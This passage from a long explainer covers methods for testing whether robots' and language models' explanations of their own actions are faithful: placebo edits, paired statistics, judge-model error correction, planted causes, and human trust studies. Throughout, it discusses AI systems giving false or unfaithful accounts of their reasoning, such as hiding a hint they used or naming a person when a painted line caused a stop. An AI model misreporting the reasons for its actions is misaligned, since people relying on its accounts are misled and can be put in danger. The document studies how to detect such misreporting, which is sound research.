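Each family explained itself better than outsiders did, and the researchers conclude that the models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. The advantage is consistent but small. An outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to a model given only the question and the answer.

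The small advantage may have another source. A model that generally gives great weight to age will tend to use age in its diagnoses and mention it in its explanations. Its explanation would then match its behaviour better than an outsider's would, even if it did not draw on the computation that produced that particular answer. In the common-cause diagram, the model's general habits would replace the scene as the common cause.

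The swap is easy to try on a robot. The tester gives a second model the same video and question, then compares how well each explanation predicts the robot's behavior in new scenes. Ordinary scenes will rarely show a difference, because the obvious cause is usually the right one. The test is more useful when the robot acts for an unusual reason. If the robot halted at a painted line as a person stepped out, the second model would almost certainly name the person as the cause. If the robot named the line, and then halted at the next line with nobody near it, that would be better evidence of self-knowledge than many correct answers about red lights.

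## Controls, sample sizes and tests with a known answer

A robot can act differently on two runs of the same scene, so a change after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused it. In an invented example, a tester has 200 scenes where the delivery robot stopped and named a person as its reason, and runs each scene three more times.

| Version of the scene | Robot stops | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with a new random seed | 192 of 200 | 96% |
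| A parked bicycle removed, the person still there | 188 of 200 | 94% |
| The person removed | 60 of 200 | 30% |

### Plain reruns and placebo edits

Rerunning the scenes unchanged measures noise. The robot stopped in all 200 original runs because the tester picked scenes in which it had stopped, and in some of them it might just as easily have driven on. Comparing the 30% stop rate with the original 100% would therefore exaggerate the person's effect.

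This mistake can be large. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected maths problems that a language model got wrong at first, then got right after being given a hint, which it didn't mention. Llama-3.1-8B solved 59% of those problems when asked again without the hint, so many of the changes could have happened without it.

Removing the bicycle is a placebo edit. It uses the same editing tool as removing the person, but the bicycle shouldn't matter. If the robot had stopped in only 60% of the scenes without the bicycle, much of the drop after removing the person could have come from the editing. The placebo object should be about as large as the person and as close to the robot's path, since a small edit in a corner of the image may disturb the network less.

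For edits to text, a paraphrase can serve as the placebo. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers should measure sensitivity to wording separately, because even a change in spacing or punctuation can alter a language model's answer.

A robot that ignored its cameras would pass every placebo test. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, therefore score robot arms on two kinds of edit. Null edits, such as an extra object away from the arm's path, should change nothing. Causal edits, such as naming a different object, should change the movement by an amount known from expert recordings. The score is

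2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

where R is the size of the response to null edits and S is the share of the required change that the robot makes. A robot that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. The same random noise goes into the edited and unedited runs, so sampling differences don't count as a response.

Removing the wrist camera from a π0.5 robot reduced how often distractors diverted it, from 68% to 12%, but also lowered its score on visual edits from 0.28 to 0.16. A test with distractors alone would have shown only the improvement. Across 36 trained versions, the score on visual edits had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

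### The 64-point effect and its uncertainty

The person's effect is the placebo rate minus the removal rate, 94 − 30 = 64 percentage points. To find its uncertainty, the tester compares the two edited versions scene by scene. Suppose the 200 pairs look like this:

| | Stops without the person | Drives on without the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops without the bicycle** | 58 | 130 |
| **Drives on without the bicycle** | 2 | 10 |

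Only the 132 scenes where the two versions differ contribute to the effect:

effect = (130 − 2) / 200 = 0.64

standard error = √[130 + 2 − (130 − 2)² / 200] / 200 ≈ 0.035

The 95% interval is the effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 57 to 71 points.

Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give almost the same interval here. Pairing matters more for small differences, such as the two-point gap between the plain rerun and the placebo edit. If the robot stopped only in the rerun for five scenes and only after the placebo edit for one, the paired interval is 2 ± 2.4 points and the unpaired one is 2 ± 4.3. The editing evidently had little effect, though it could have lowered the stopping rate by up to four points.

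*ChunkTrust* (2026) reports that a change to how a robot executes its planned movements raised success from 1,134 to 1,270 of 2,000 simulated episodes, a gain of 6.8 percentage points with an interval of 3.75 to 9.95. Only 1,240 episodes had an exact match in scene and instruction, yet the interval for those episodes was narrower than for the full set, at 5.08 to 10.08 points.

Testers who make many comparisons need wider intervals, since some differences will look real by chance. For example, Rahimiakbar and colleagues saw wrong answers rise by 10 points after they added a written hint to their image marks, with an interval of 2 to 18 points. After a correction for all 24 comparisons, the interval included zero. The 68-point fall in silent errors is too large for the correction to matter.

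### What the remaining 30% may mean

The 60 stops without a person could mean that the robot stops every time in 60 particular scenes, or that it stops about 30% of the time in every scene. Rerunning each edited scene ten times would distinguish these two cases.

In the first case, those scenes probably contain something else that would stop the robot on its own, such as a painted line, or a trace of the person, such as a shadow. The tester can remove these too and see whether the robot drives on. In the second case, the robot seems prone to stopping in general, perhaps because the pavement is narrow or because the edits, unlike the removal of a bicycle, leave an odd patch in its path.

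Some of the 30% of accounts may only have left out a second cause, so they were not necessarily all false. The robot might also name a person whenever it stops, so the 64-point effect does not mean that 64% of the accounts were faithful.

A yes-or-no outcome can also hide an effect. Without the person, the robot may still stop but brake two seconds later. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Success All You Need?* that a robot arm's successful movements can change considerably under altered conditions even when its success rate doesn't. In one task with a shifted camera angle, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and still counted as successful. The tester should record when and how hard the robot brakes, not only whether it stops.

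### Which observations count as independent

The interval of 57 to 71 points assumes 200 unrelated scenes. If they come from 20 streets with ten scenes each, the scenes on one street may share a painted line or a row of doorways. The interval then widens by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of scenes per street and ρ is the correlation of the effect between scenes on the same street. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the interval becomes about 51 to 77 points. A 64-point effect easily survives this, but a 10-point effect would not.

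Testers often resample the groups instead of estimating ρ. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) used 400 matched robot set-ups, ten for each of 40 tasks. The researchers drew 40 tasks at random with replacement, kept all ten set-ups for each, recalculated the result and repeated this 4,000 times. The spread of the results gave the interval. They also repeated the whole evaluation with a new seed for the three models whose actions involve chance.

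Running each of 200 scenes ten times gives 2,000 runs but only 200 scenes. The extra runs show how reliably the robot stops in those scenes and reveal little about new ones. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which reran a fixed set of tasks with three seeds, warns against treating the spread between seeds as a confidence interval over tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects. If a factory robot does several jobs in a row, each job starts from the state the previous one left, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends counting whole runs or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

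Many robot experiments have too few trials to detect small differences, even when every trial is independent. According to *RoboLab* (2026), when the true rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way with ten trials and about 10 points with 100.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the robot stops for a person in 300 independent trials out of 300. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

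p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a robot stops for a person in all 300 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1% in conditions like those of the trials. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A robot that meets 1,000 people a day could still fail to stop for almost ten of them. If the 300 trials were 30 scenes run ten times each, the limit for new scenes would be nearer 10%.

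A perfect score on a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot closed a laptop lid in 30 of 30 trials with cameras in unfamiliar positions, but the 95% interval for its success rate still extended down to 88.7%. Similarly, the judge model that Rahimiakbar and colleagues used matched the final human label on all 58 text cues in an audit, which is still consistent with an error rate of about 5%.

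### Correcting for a judge model's errors

Suppose a judge model reads 1,000 of the delivery robot's accounts and flags 25% as inconsistent with its movement. Its sensitivity, the share of inconsistent accounts that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of consistent accounts that it passes, is 85%. The true rate of inconsistency is then

(flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

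= (0.25 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75 ≈ 0.13

If 133 of 1,000 accounts are inconsistent, the judge correctly flags 120 of them. It also wrongly flags 130 of the other 867 (15%), for a total of 250 flags. More than half of the flagged accounts are therefore consistent, so an individual flag is not proof of inconsistency.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and show how to calculate its uncertainty. Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from accounts that people have labelled. With n judged accounts, of which a share p are flagged, and with m₁ inconsistent and m₀ consistent accounts in the labelled set, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

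[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. With 100 labelled accounts of each kind, the 13% carries a margin of about nine points either way. Most of this comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Judging 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000 would only reduce the margin to about eight points, while labelling 400 consistent accounts instead of 100 would reduce it to between five and six.

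If the judge flags fewer than 15% of accounts, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction, sets such results to zero. A negative result may mean that the judge's specificity is higher on the new accounts than on the labelled ones.

Comparing two robots is riskier, because the judge may make different errors on each. Suppose a second robot has the same true rate of 13% but writes longer accounts, and the judge's specificity on these is only 80%. The judge flags 29% of them, and a correction based on the first robot's figures gives 19%, so the two robots appear to differ by six points even though they are equally consistent.

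In a severe case reported by Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two language models answered biology questions, and one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Anyone comparing robots should therefore label accounts from each robot, and do so again after training against a judge, as Foutter and colleagues did with Pinocchio.

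### Planting the cause

All these precautions make a check more precise, but a precise check can still measure the wrong thing. To test the check itself, a tester needs an agent whose real cause is already known. One way is to build that cause in:

1. Train one delivery robot on demonstrations in which it turns left at a blue floor marking, and a twin on the same routes with the markings placed at random. Leave out any written explanation of the turns.
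2. Confirm that the first robot turns because of the marking and the twin does not.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which robot is which run the check on both.
4. Ask each robot why it turned.

A good check identifies the marking as a cause of the first robot's turns but not of the twin's. If only the first robot's account cites the marking, the account probably reflects what the robot learned. If both accounts cite it, the robots may just be describing something conspicuous on the floor. The training data must not explain the turns. An explanation that cited the marking would give the robot the answer, and any other explanation would teach it a false account.

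*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) planted a similar link in a real robot. During training, instructions to go for a red target always came with a left camera view, and instructions to go for a blue target always came with a right camera view. The test reversed the pairing. A robot that had learned to follow the view would then make errors, and an accurate account of those errors would have to mention the view.

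Engineers can also build the cause into the controller themselves. In *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a simulated robot drives towards a person and comes within 0.3 metres because one internal signal blocks the braking that another would have triggered. Several standard methods for examining a network's internals gave conflicting results. When the researchers switched off the blocking signal throughout the run, a backup signal became active and drove the robot on at half speed, so it still came too close. The true cause therefore seemed to make no difference until the researchers also kept the backup idle. The test itself had created another case of overdetermination, this time inside the controller.

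### Planted preferences and self-reports

The most detailed comparisons of planted causes with self-reports come from language models without bodies. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as a Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

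The researchers used each model's new choices to work out the weights it actually used, then asked the model to state those weights in a separate conversation. A correlation of 1 between the stated and actual weights would mean a perfect match in pattern.

| Stated weights compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
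| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is a control that shows how well a model could do by guessing. The reports contained information about the planted preferences, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

In a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-32B in the same way, with no training on reports. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the planted preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. With three times as much training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned the choices about as well, but the reports of the 4B and 8B versions tended to be the opposite of their behaviour.

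For a robot, this means that reliably turning at the marking does not show whether it can report the marking. A tester should also repeat the test on the version users will get, because further training can change the accuracy of its reports much more than its behaviour.

### How faithfulness metrics do against known causes

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested the metrics by planting beliefs in language models. They gave one copy of a model the belief that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the belief that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons. A useful metric gives a higher score to the explanation that matches the copy's own belief. The table shows how often each metric did so across four tasks and two models.

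| What the metric looks at | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer changes when the reasoning stops early | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Whether it changes when dots replace the reasoning | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Whether it changes after someone inserts a mistake | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Whether it stays the same after a paraphrase | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Whether the same input words matter for the answer and the reasoning | 0.32 | 0.94 |
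| Whether an explanation given afterwards helps another model predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these figures with 0.50 for random guessing. The paraphrase metric scored above 0.50 in all eight cases, but clearly above it in only five. The other metrics did well in some cases and badly in others. The figures in the last row are very low partly because that metric gives only a few possible scores and a tie counts as a failure. Some attempts to plant a belief also failed, particularly in a task about capital cities, so the "known" answer there was doubtful.

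Angdembay and colleagues instead compared metrics with human labels, using AUROC. This is the probability that a metric gives a random unfaithful trace a higher suspicion score than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. A metric that deletes reasoning steps and checks whether the answer changes scored 0.349, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. A judge model scored 0.782 overall but 0.679 on traces with wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without the deleted steps, so the deletion metric wrongly scores its reasoning as unfaithful. Human labels are not known causes, but the deletion metric also did worse than chance on the traces that followed a hint.

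Deleting a capable robot's trace may be misleading for the same reason, and even contradicting the trace can be. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the first reasoning step of a language model agent and found its answer essentially unchanged in 77% of 30 audited traces. Khanzadeh takes this as proof that the reasoning is for show, but the model often noticed and corrected the contradiction in later steps, and those steps may well have influenced the answer.

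Different metrics also agree poorly with each other. In a small comparison, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.30 between its own metric and earlier ones. A result based on just one metric therefore depends partly on which metric the tester chose. *SIFT* (2026) proposes a sensible minimum requirement for any detector of unfaithful reasoning: its verdict should stay the same after edits that leave the truth unchanged and reverse after edits that reverse the truth.

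### Reading conflicting results

| Results | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The account fits the scene and movement, but removing the named object changes nothing | The account is wrong, or something else was also enough | Remove the named object and its rivals together |
| Removing the object changes the action, but rewriting the trace does not | The object matters, but probably not through the text | Test the account by changing scenes, and don't rely on the text to steer the robot |
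| Rewriting the trace changes the action, but the trace misdescribes the scene | The text guides the robot and passes on its errors | Treat the account as false and the error as a safety problem |
| Deleting the trace changes the action, but contradicting it does not | The network needs some text but not its meaning, or it corrected the contradiction | Try filler of equal length, and read anything written after the edit |
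| Attention falls on the object, but removing it changes nothing | The network located the object without needing it | Look for a second cause or a backup route |
| The placebo edit changes the action about as often as the real one | The editing disturbs the robot | Improve the edit before drawing any conclusion |
| The check finds a planted cause, but the account omits it | The check works and the account is incomplete | Look for similar omissions where nobody planted a cause |
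| The check misses a planted cause that clearly works | The check is too weak | Disregard its earlier findings of "no effect" |

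## How people respond to true and false accounts

Suppose a tester has established that the delivery robot stops only at painted lines, although it always says it stopped for a person. A passer-by who believes this account may step in front of the robot where there is no line. Researchers need human participants to find out whether people notice that such an account is false, and what they do if they don't notice, because tests of the robot can't show either.

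Studies of trust are therefore part of the check, but people's trust in an account is evidence only that it is plausible, not that it matches the real causes of the robot's actions.

### Trust, comfort, reliance and prediction

Researchers measure several different things under the name of trust, and a result for one often fails to hold for another.

| Measure | How to take it with the delivery robot |
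|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ask people how much they trust the robot, on a scale |
| Comfort | Ask how comfortable they would feel walking in front of it |
| Reliance | Record whether they actually step out in front of it |
| Prediction | Show them a new scene and ask whether the robot will stop |

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, argue that explanations should produce calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the robot can really do. People overuse a robot they trust too much and leave it idle if they trust it too little, so a higher trust score is not always better. Trust also has to be calibrated to each setting. Their example is a vehicle that drives well on highways and worse in cities, so a single overall level of trust would be wrong in both places. Similarly, a pedestrian with calibrated trust would rely on the delivery robot only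 at painted lines.

Sanneman and Shah also separate how well a robot does its task from how well it explains it, since a robot can be good at one and bad at the other. They recommend combining a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) supports this recommendation, since participants' behaviour showed changes in trust that their survey answers did not.

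### A classifier with true and random explanations

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports the experiment that most directly varied the truth of explanations, though it used a text classifier instead of a robot. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with the classifier's verdict on each. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it highlighted the words that had decided its verdict, random words, or nothing. The nine combinations were tested on a total of 286 valid participants.

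The last column below shows what share of the time people switched to the classifier's label when their own was correct and the classifier's was wrong.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust (out of 5) | Followed it into an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | decisive | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | decisive | 2.6 | 12% |
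| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | decisive | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 7% |

The classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than the explanations did, and no explanation raised trust. When the classifier was 76% accurate, random highlights lowered trust and true ones did not. People therefore responded to the difference, but they may have done so because random words look like nonsense. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful still need to be tested. Such explanations are the usual problem with robots.

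People who saw highlights of the words that actually decided the 97% classifier's answers said they trusted it less than people who saw no highlights, yet they followed its wrong answers six times as often. A faithful explanation can evidently make a wrong answer more convincing. The size of this effect is uncertain. The classifier made only about one error per set of tweets and each condition had about 32 people, so the comparison is between roughly eleven people who followed a wrong answer and two who did. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

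The 3% classifier was the 97% one trained on reversed labels, so its verdicts were just as predictable. Anyone who noticed could have done very well by choosing the opposite. Participants still rated it much less predictable, at 2.1 against 3.2 without highlights. To find out whether people can predict a robot, researchers should therefore have them make predictions instead of asking how predictable it seems.

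### Cars that misdescribe what they are doing

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) varied a simulated self-driving car's account of its actions while keeping the actions the same. They showed 232 people short videos in which the car always drove correctly. Each participant saw nine situations in three versions, for a total of 27 videos in random order. In the first version of one situation, the car truthfully said "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". In the second, it gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. In the third, it also misdescribed its own movement, saying it was merging right.

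| Rating after the video | True account | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The wrong reason alone lowered comfort by a little under half a standard deviation and satisfaction by more than a full one. It also lowered confidence in the car's driving, although the driving was identical. This loss of confidence may be reasonable, though Kaufman and colleagues find it surprising. A passenger who hears "cyclist" when a pedestrian is crossing can't know whether the car has only used the wrong word or has failed to recognize a person. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when acting on the wrong words would have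 caused an accident.

Participants saw the same situation with different accounts, which probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be on the road. The "reliance" in the table is also a stated preference, because participants had no way to take over the driving.

Two related studies varied how much detail a self-driving car's explanations gave. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), specific explanations could expose the car's perception errors, but errors without consequences had no significant effect on perceived safety or anxiety. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) compared low and high error rates and found that detailed explanations combined with frequent errors generally made passengers feel less safe. A developer who judged explanations by how safe passengers felt could therefore be tempted to make the explanations vaguer, which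 would hide the car's errors without fixing them.

### Reasons that listeners can't check

All of the false accounts in Kaufman and colleagues' videos contradicted something on the screen. In the terms used for the delivery robot, either the presence claim or the movement claim was false. If the robot stops near a person and falsely says it stopped because of them, a bystander can see the person and the stop but can't see whether the person caused it. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabitza and others, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe the system anyway.

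The false reason may even sound better than the true one. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people what explanations they would expect from household robots. Most of the 1,800 answers attributed perception, desires or thought to the robot, as in "It saw creases in the fabric". The false reason, "I stopped because a person stepped out", fits this pattern much better than the true one, "I am programmed to halt at painted lines".

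A robot's explanation can restore people's trust even when they can't check it. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through. Half read only "I'm busy," while the others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points.

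| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| A reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. On a longer questionnaire, scores fell by 6.4 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.8 with the reason. Webb and colleagues treat these as different outcomes because only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are nearly the same size, so the comparison is poor evidence that the reason helped.

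The robot's reason was true, since it was helping someone out of the players' sight, but the players couldn't verify that. If it had sent the same message while standing idle in the next room, they would have had no grounds for rating it differently. People do seem to care about honesty when they learn of a lie. According to a summary of *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with 156 participants, explanations raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed orders and reduced it in one that had lied.

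Blind users are even less able to compare a robot's words with the scene. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot guide dog with two blind or visually impaired people and ten sighted people wearing eye masks. As the robot led each person along a hallway, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced remarks of at most eight words. In one version, the model received only the detected obstacles. In two others, it also received the planned path, and in one of these the robot spoke more often.

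Trust correlated strongly with satisfaction with the explanations. The version with the path and less frequent remarks generally scored highest on both. There were only 12 participants, and they rated trust and satisfaction on the same form after each walk, so the correlation could partly reflect how much they enjoyed the walk.

Young and colleagues did not vary whether the remarks were true, but their set-up makes it urgent to know how people respond to false ones. In the version without the path, the language model had no information about where the robot was going, so a remark such as "Continue forward safely" was a guess. Even with the path, the model received only the planner's route, not the reasons for it, so "Chair on left, moving right" was an inference about why the robot turned, and the user had to act on it immediately.

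### Accounts that improve people's decisions

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested accounts that a program generated from the robot's own decision process. In an online game, a simulated robot scanned eight buildings per mission and told its human teammate whether each was safe. The teammate then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Teammates who entered a dangerous building without it had to restart the mission. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen.

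The robot gave its verdict alone, added a confidence figure such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or added what its sensors had detected. Of the 140 participants in the analysis, 68 worked with the faulty robot:

| Faulty robot | Verdict alone | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Verdicts followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
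| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

When they saw a confidence figure, people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one, which scored 6.18 for trust. Their decisions showed less sign of overtrust than these ratings did. They followed the robot's verdicts more often, but the increase was not statistically significant. That rate is also hard to interpret, because it combines following good advice with following bad advice.

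The published averages allow an estimate of each. Let e be the share of verdicts that were wrong, which Wang and colleagues put at 16.7%. Let a be the share of right verdicts that people followed, and b the share of wrong ones. Then

verdicts followed = (1 − e)a + e·b

correct decisions = (1 − e)a + e(1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves e(2b − 1), which gives b and then a.

| Faulty robot | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed |
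|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 78% | 57% |
| With confidence | 96% | 28% |
| With sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

The estimate is rough because it assumes the same error rate in every group, and restarted missions could have changed that rate. Still, the explanations appear to have made people follow more of the good advice and less of the bad, though how often they followed advice overall changed little. With the robot that was always right, the explanations made no significant difference.

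These accounts probably helped because they revealed when the robot was likely to be wrong. When the robot missed a gunman, its sensor readings often conflicted, which lowered the confidence figure. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a study that used the same game with four kinds of message. Better explanations were again associated with better decisions when the robot's ability was low.

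Explanations of individual predictions don't always have this benefit. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people whose accuracy averaged 63% without help worked with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations did not improve their accuracy or the calibration of their trust, and accuracy tended to be slightly lower with them. Judging from the statistics, there were only about 27 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

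### Live displays, written summaries and fuller reasons

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of explaining a robot arm that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. The 150 participants watched videos of one success and one failure. One group saw only the videos. Each of the other groups also saw a live display of the robot's planned steps, a live display of the forces on its gripper, both displays, or a written summary at the end. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle, then predicted its next actions in a new video that came with no explanation.

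Compared with no explanation, the display of planned steps raised people's trust by about 0.6 standard deviations and their prediction accuracy by nearly 0.8, judging from the reported test statistics. The display of forces alone had no significant effect on either measure, but the two together did slightly better than the planned steps alone. The written summary improved prediction accuracy by about 0.55 standard deviations but did not raise trust.

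The evidence for differences in trust is weaker than that for differences in prediction. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and only the two larger gains in prediction would remain significant after a strict correction for that number. The summary also came after the movement, while the displays ran during it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of timing. Edmonds and colleagues compared the groups' trust ratings with each other but not with the robot's success rate, so the results don't show whether any group's trust was calibrated.

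Fuller explanations can also change how people judge an action. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, had 162 people read stories about a household robot that couldn't do what its user asked. In one story, the user wanted groceries on the kitchen counter, but another family member had told the robot to keep off it. The robot either did nothing and gave no explanation, or put the groceries on the table and explained itself in one of three ways. When it mentioned only the type of conflict, participants called its alternative appropriate in 47.5% of responses. This rose to 67.9% when it gave the reason for the conflict, and to 76.5% when it also justified its choice.

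The alternative was the same each time, so the words alone changed people's opinion of it. All the reasons were true within the stories, but an equally detailed false reason might have persuaded people just as well. The online study also had no version in which the robot found an alternative and stayed silent, so it can't show how much of the gain in trust over a robot that did nothing came from the explanation. A second study, with 24 people, included that version, but its findings came from interviews.

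Good reasons did not make every action acceptable to people. In one story, the robot couldn't walk the dogs, so it opened the back door to let them out. Despite the explanations, 65% of people considered this inappropriate.

### Reasons with nothing in them

Some explanations persuade people without giving them any information. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) in which people agreed to a request more often when it came with a reason, and a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a real one. When agreeing had more serious consequences, people paid attention and the informative reason worked better. Psychologists call nonsensical reasons "placebic" information, after the placebo pill.

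Something similar may happen with machines. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports on 213 people who used a system that searches for good settings by trial and error. Adding an explanation, whether in pictures, rules or ordinary sentences, raised their trust but not their scores for how understandable and predictable the system was. The explanations had real content, but the extra trust did not seem to depend on people feeling they understood the system better.

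In Wang and colleagues' game, showing people a confidence figure with no explanation raised their ratings of how well they understood the faulty robot's decision-making from 3.66 to 5.51 out of 7. The figure was useful for deciding when to put on protective gear, but it gave no information about how the robot worked or that its camera was broken.

Longer explanations can also raise trust. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) showed 100 people a robot's route with seven kinds of explanation and asked whether they trusted the explanation to be correct. Giving a reason, such as that a move led to the shortest route, raised trust. But people also trusted a plain list of every move, without reasons, more than a shorter list of the moves that mattered. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long list only seemed to contain more support.

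A robot can also appeal to people without giving a reason. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's facial and vocal expressions after an error made users feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. Pessimistic participants gave more weight to whether the robot corrected the mistake. Such expressions would be a useful control in studies of explanations, because if an account raises trust no more than a sad expression does, its content is probably not the cause.

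### Varying the action and the account separately

To find out what a false account costs, a study has to vary whether the robot acted rightly and whether its account was true, independently of each other. The researchers must know the real cause, so they should write the rule into a simulated robot themselves. Suppose the rule is to halt at painted lines and ignore people. Each participant watches several scenes from one of the four cells:

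| What participants see | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|
| A person steps out at a line, and the robot stops | "I stopped because of the line on the ground" | "I stopped because a person stepped out" |
| A person steps out on plain pavement, and the robot drives on | "I drove on because there was no line" | "I drove on because the person was far enough away" |

The false accounts must be as long and believable as the true ones, and nothing in the scene should obviously contradict them. Otherwise the study would repeat what Kaufman and colleagues have already shown about visible errors.

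Participants then cross a virtual street in front of the robot many times, without hearing any further accounts. They gain points for crossing promptly and lose many for being hit. Half of the crossings have a painted line. The main result is how often people cross at lines minus how often they cross elsewhere. Suppose people who heard true accounts of the robot's stops cross 90% of the time at lines and 15% elsewhere, a difference of 75 percentage points, while those who heard false accounts cross 85% and 80% of the time, a difference of 5. A researcher who measured only how often people crossed overall would find 52.5% after true accounts and 82.5% after false ones, and might conclude that the false accounts had built more trust.

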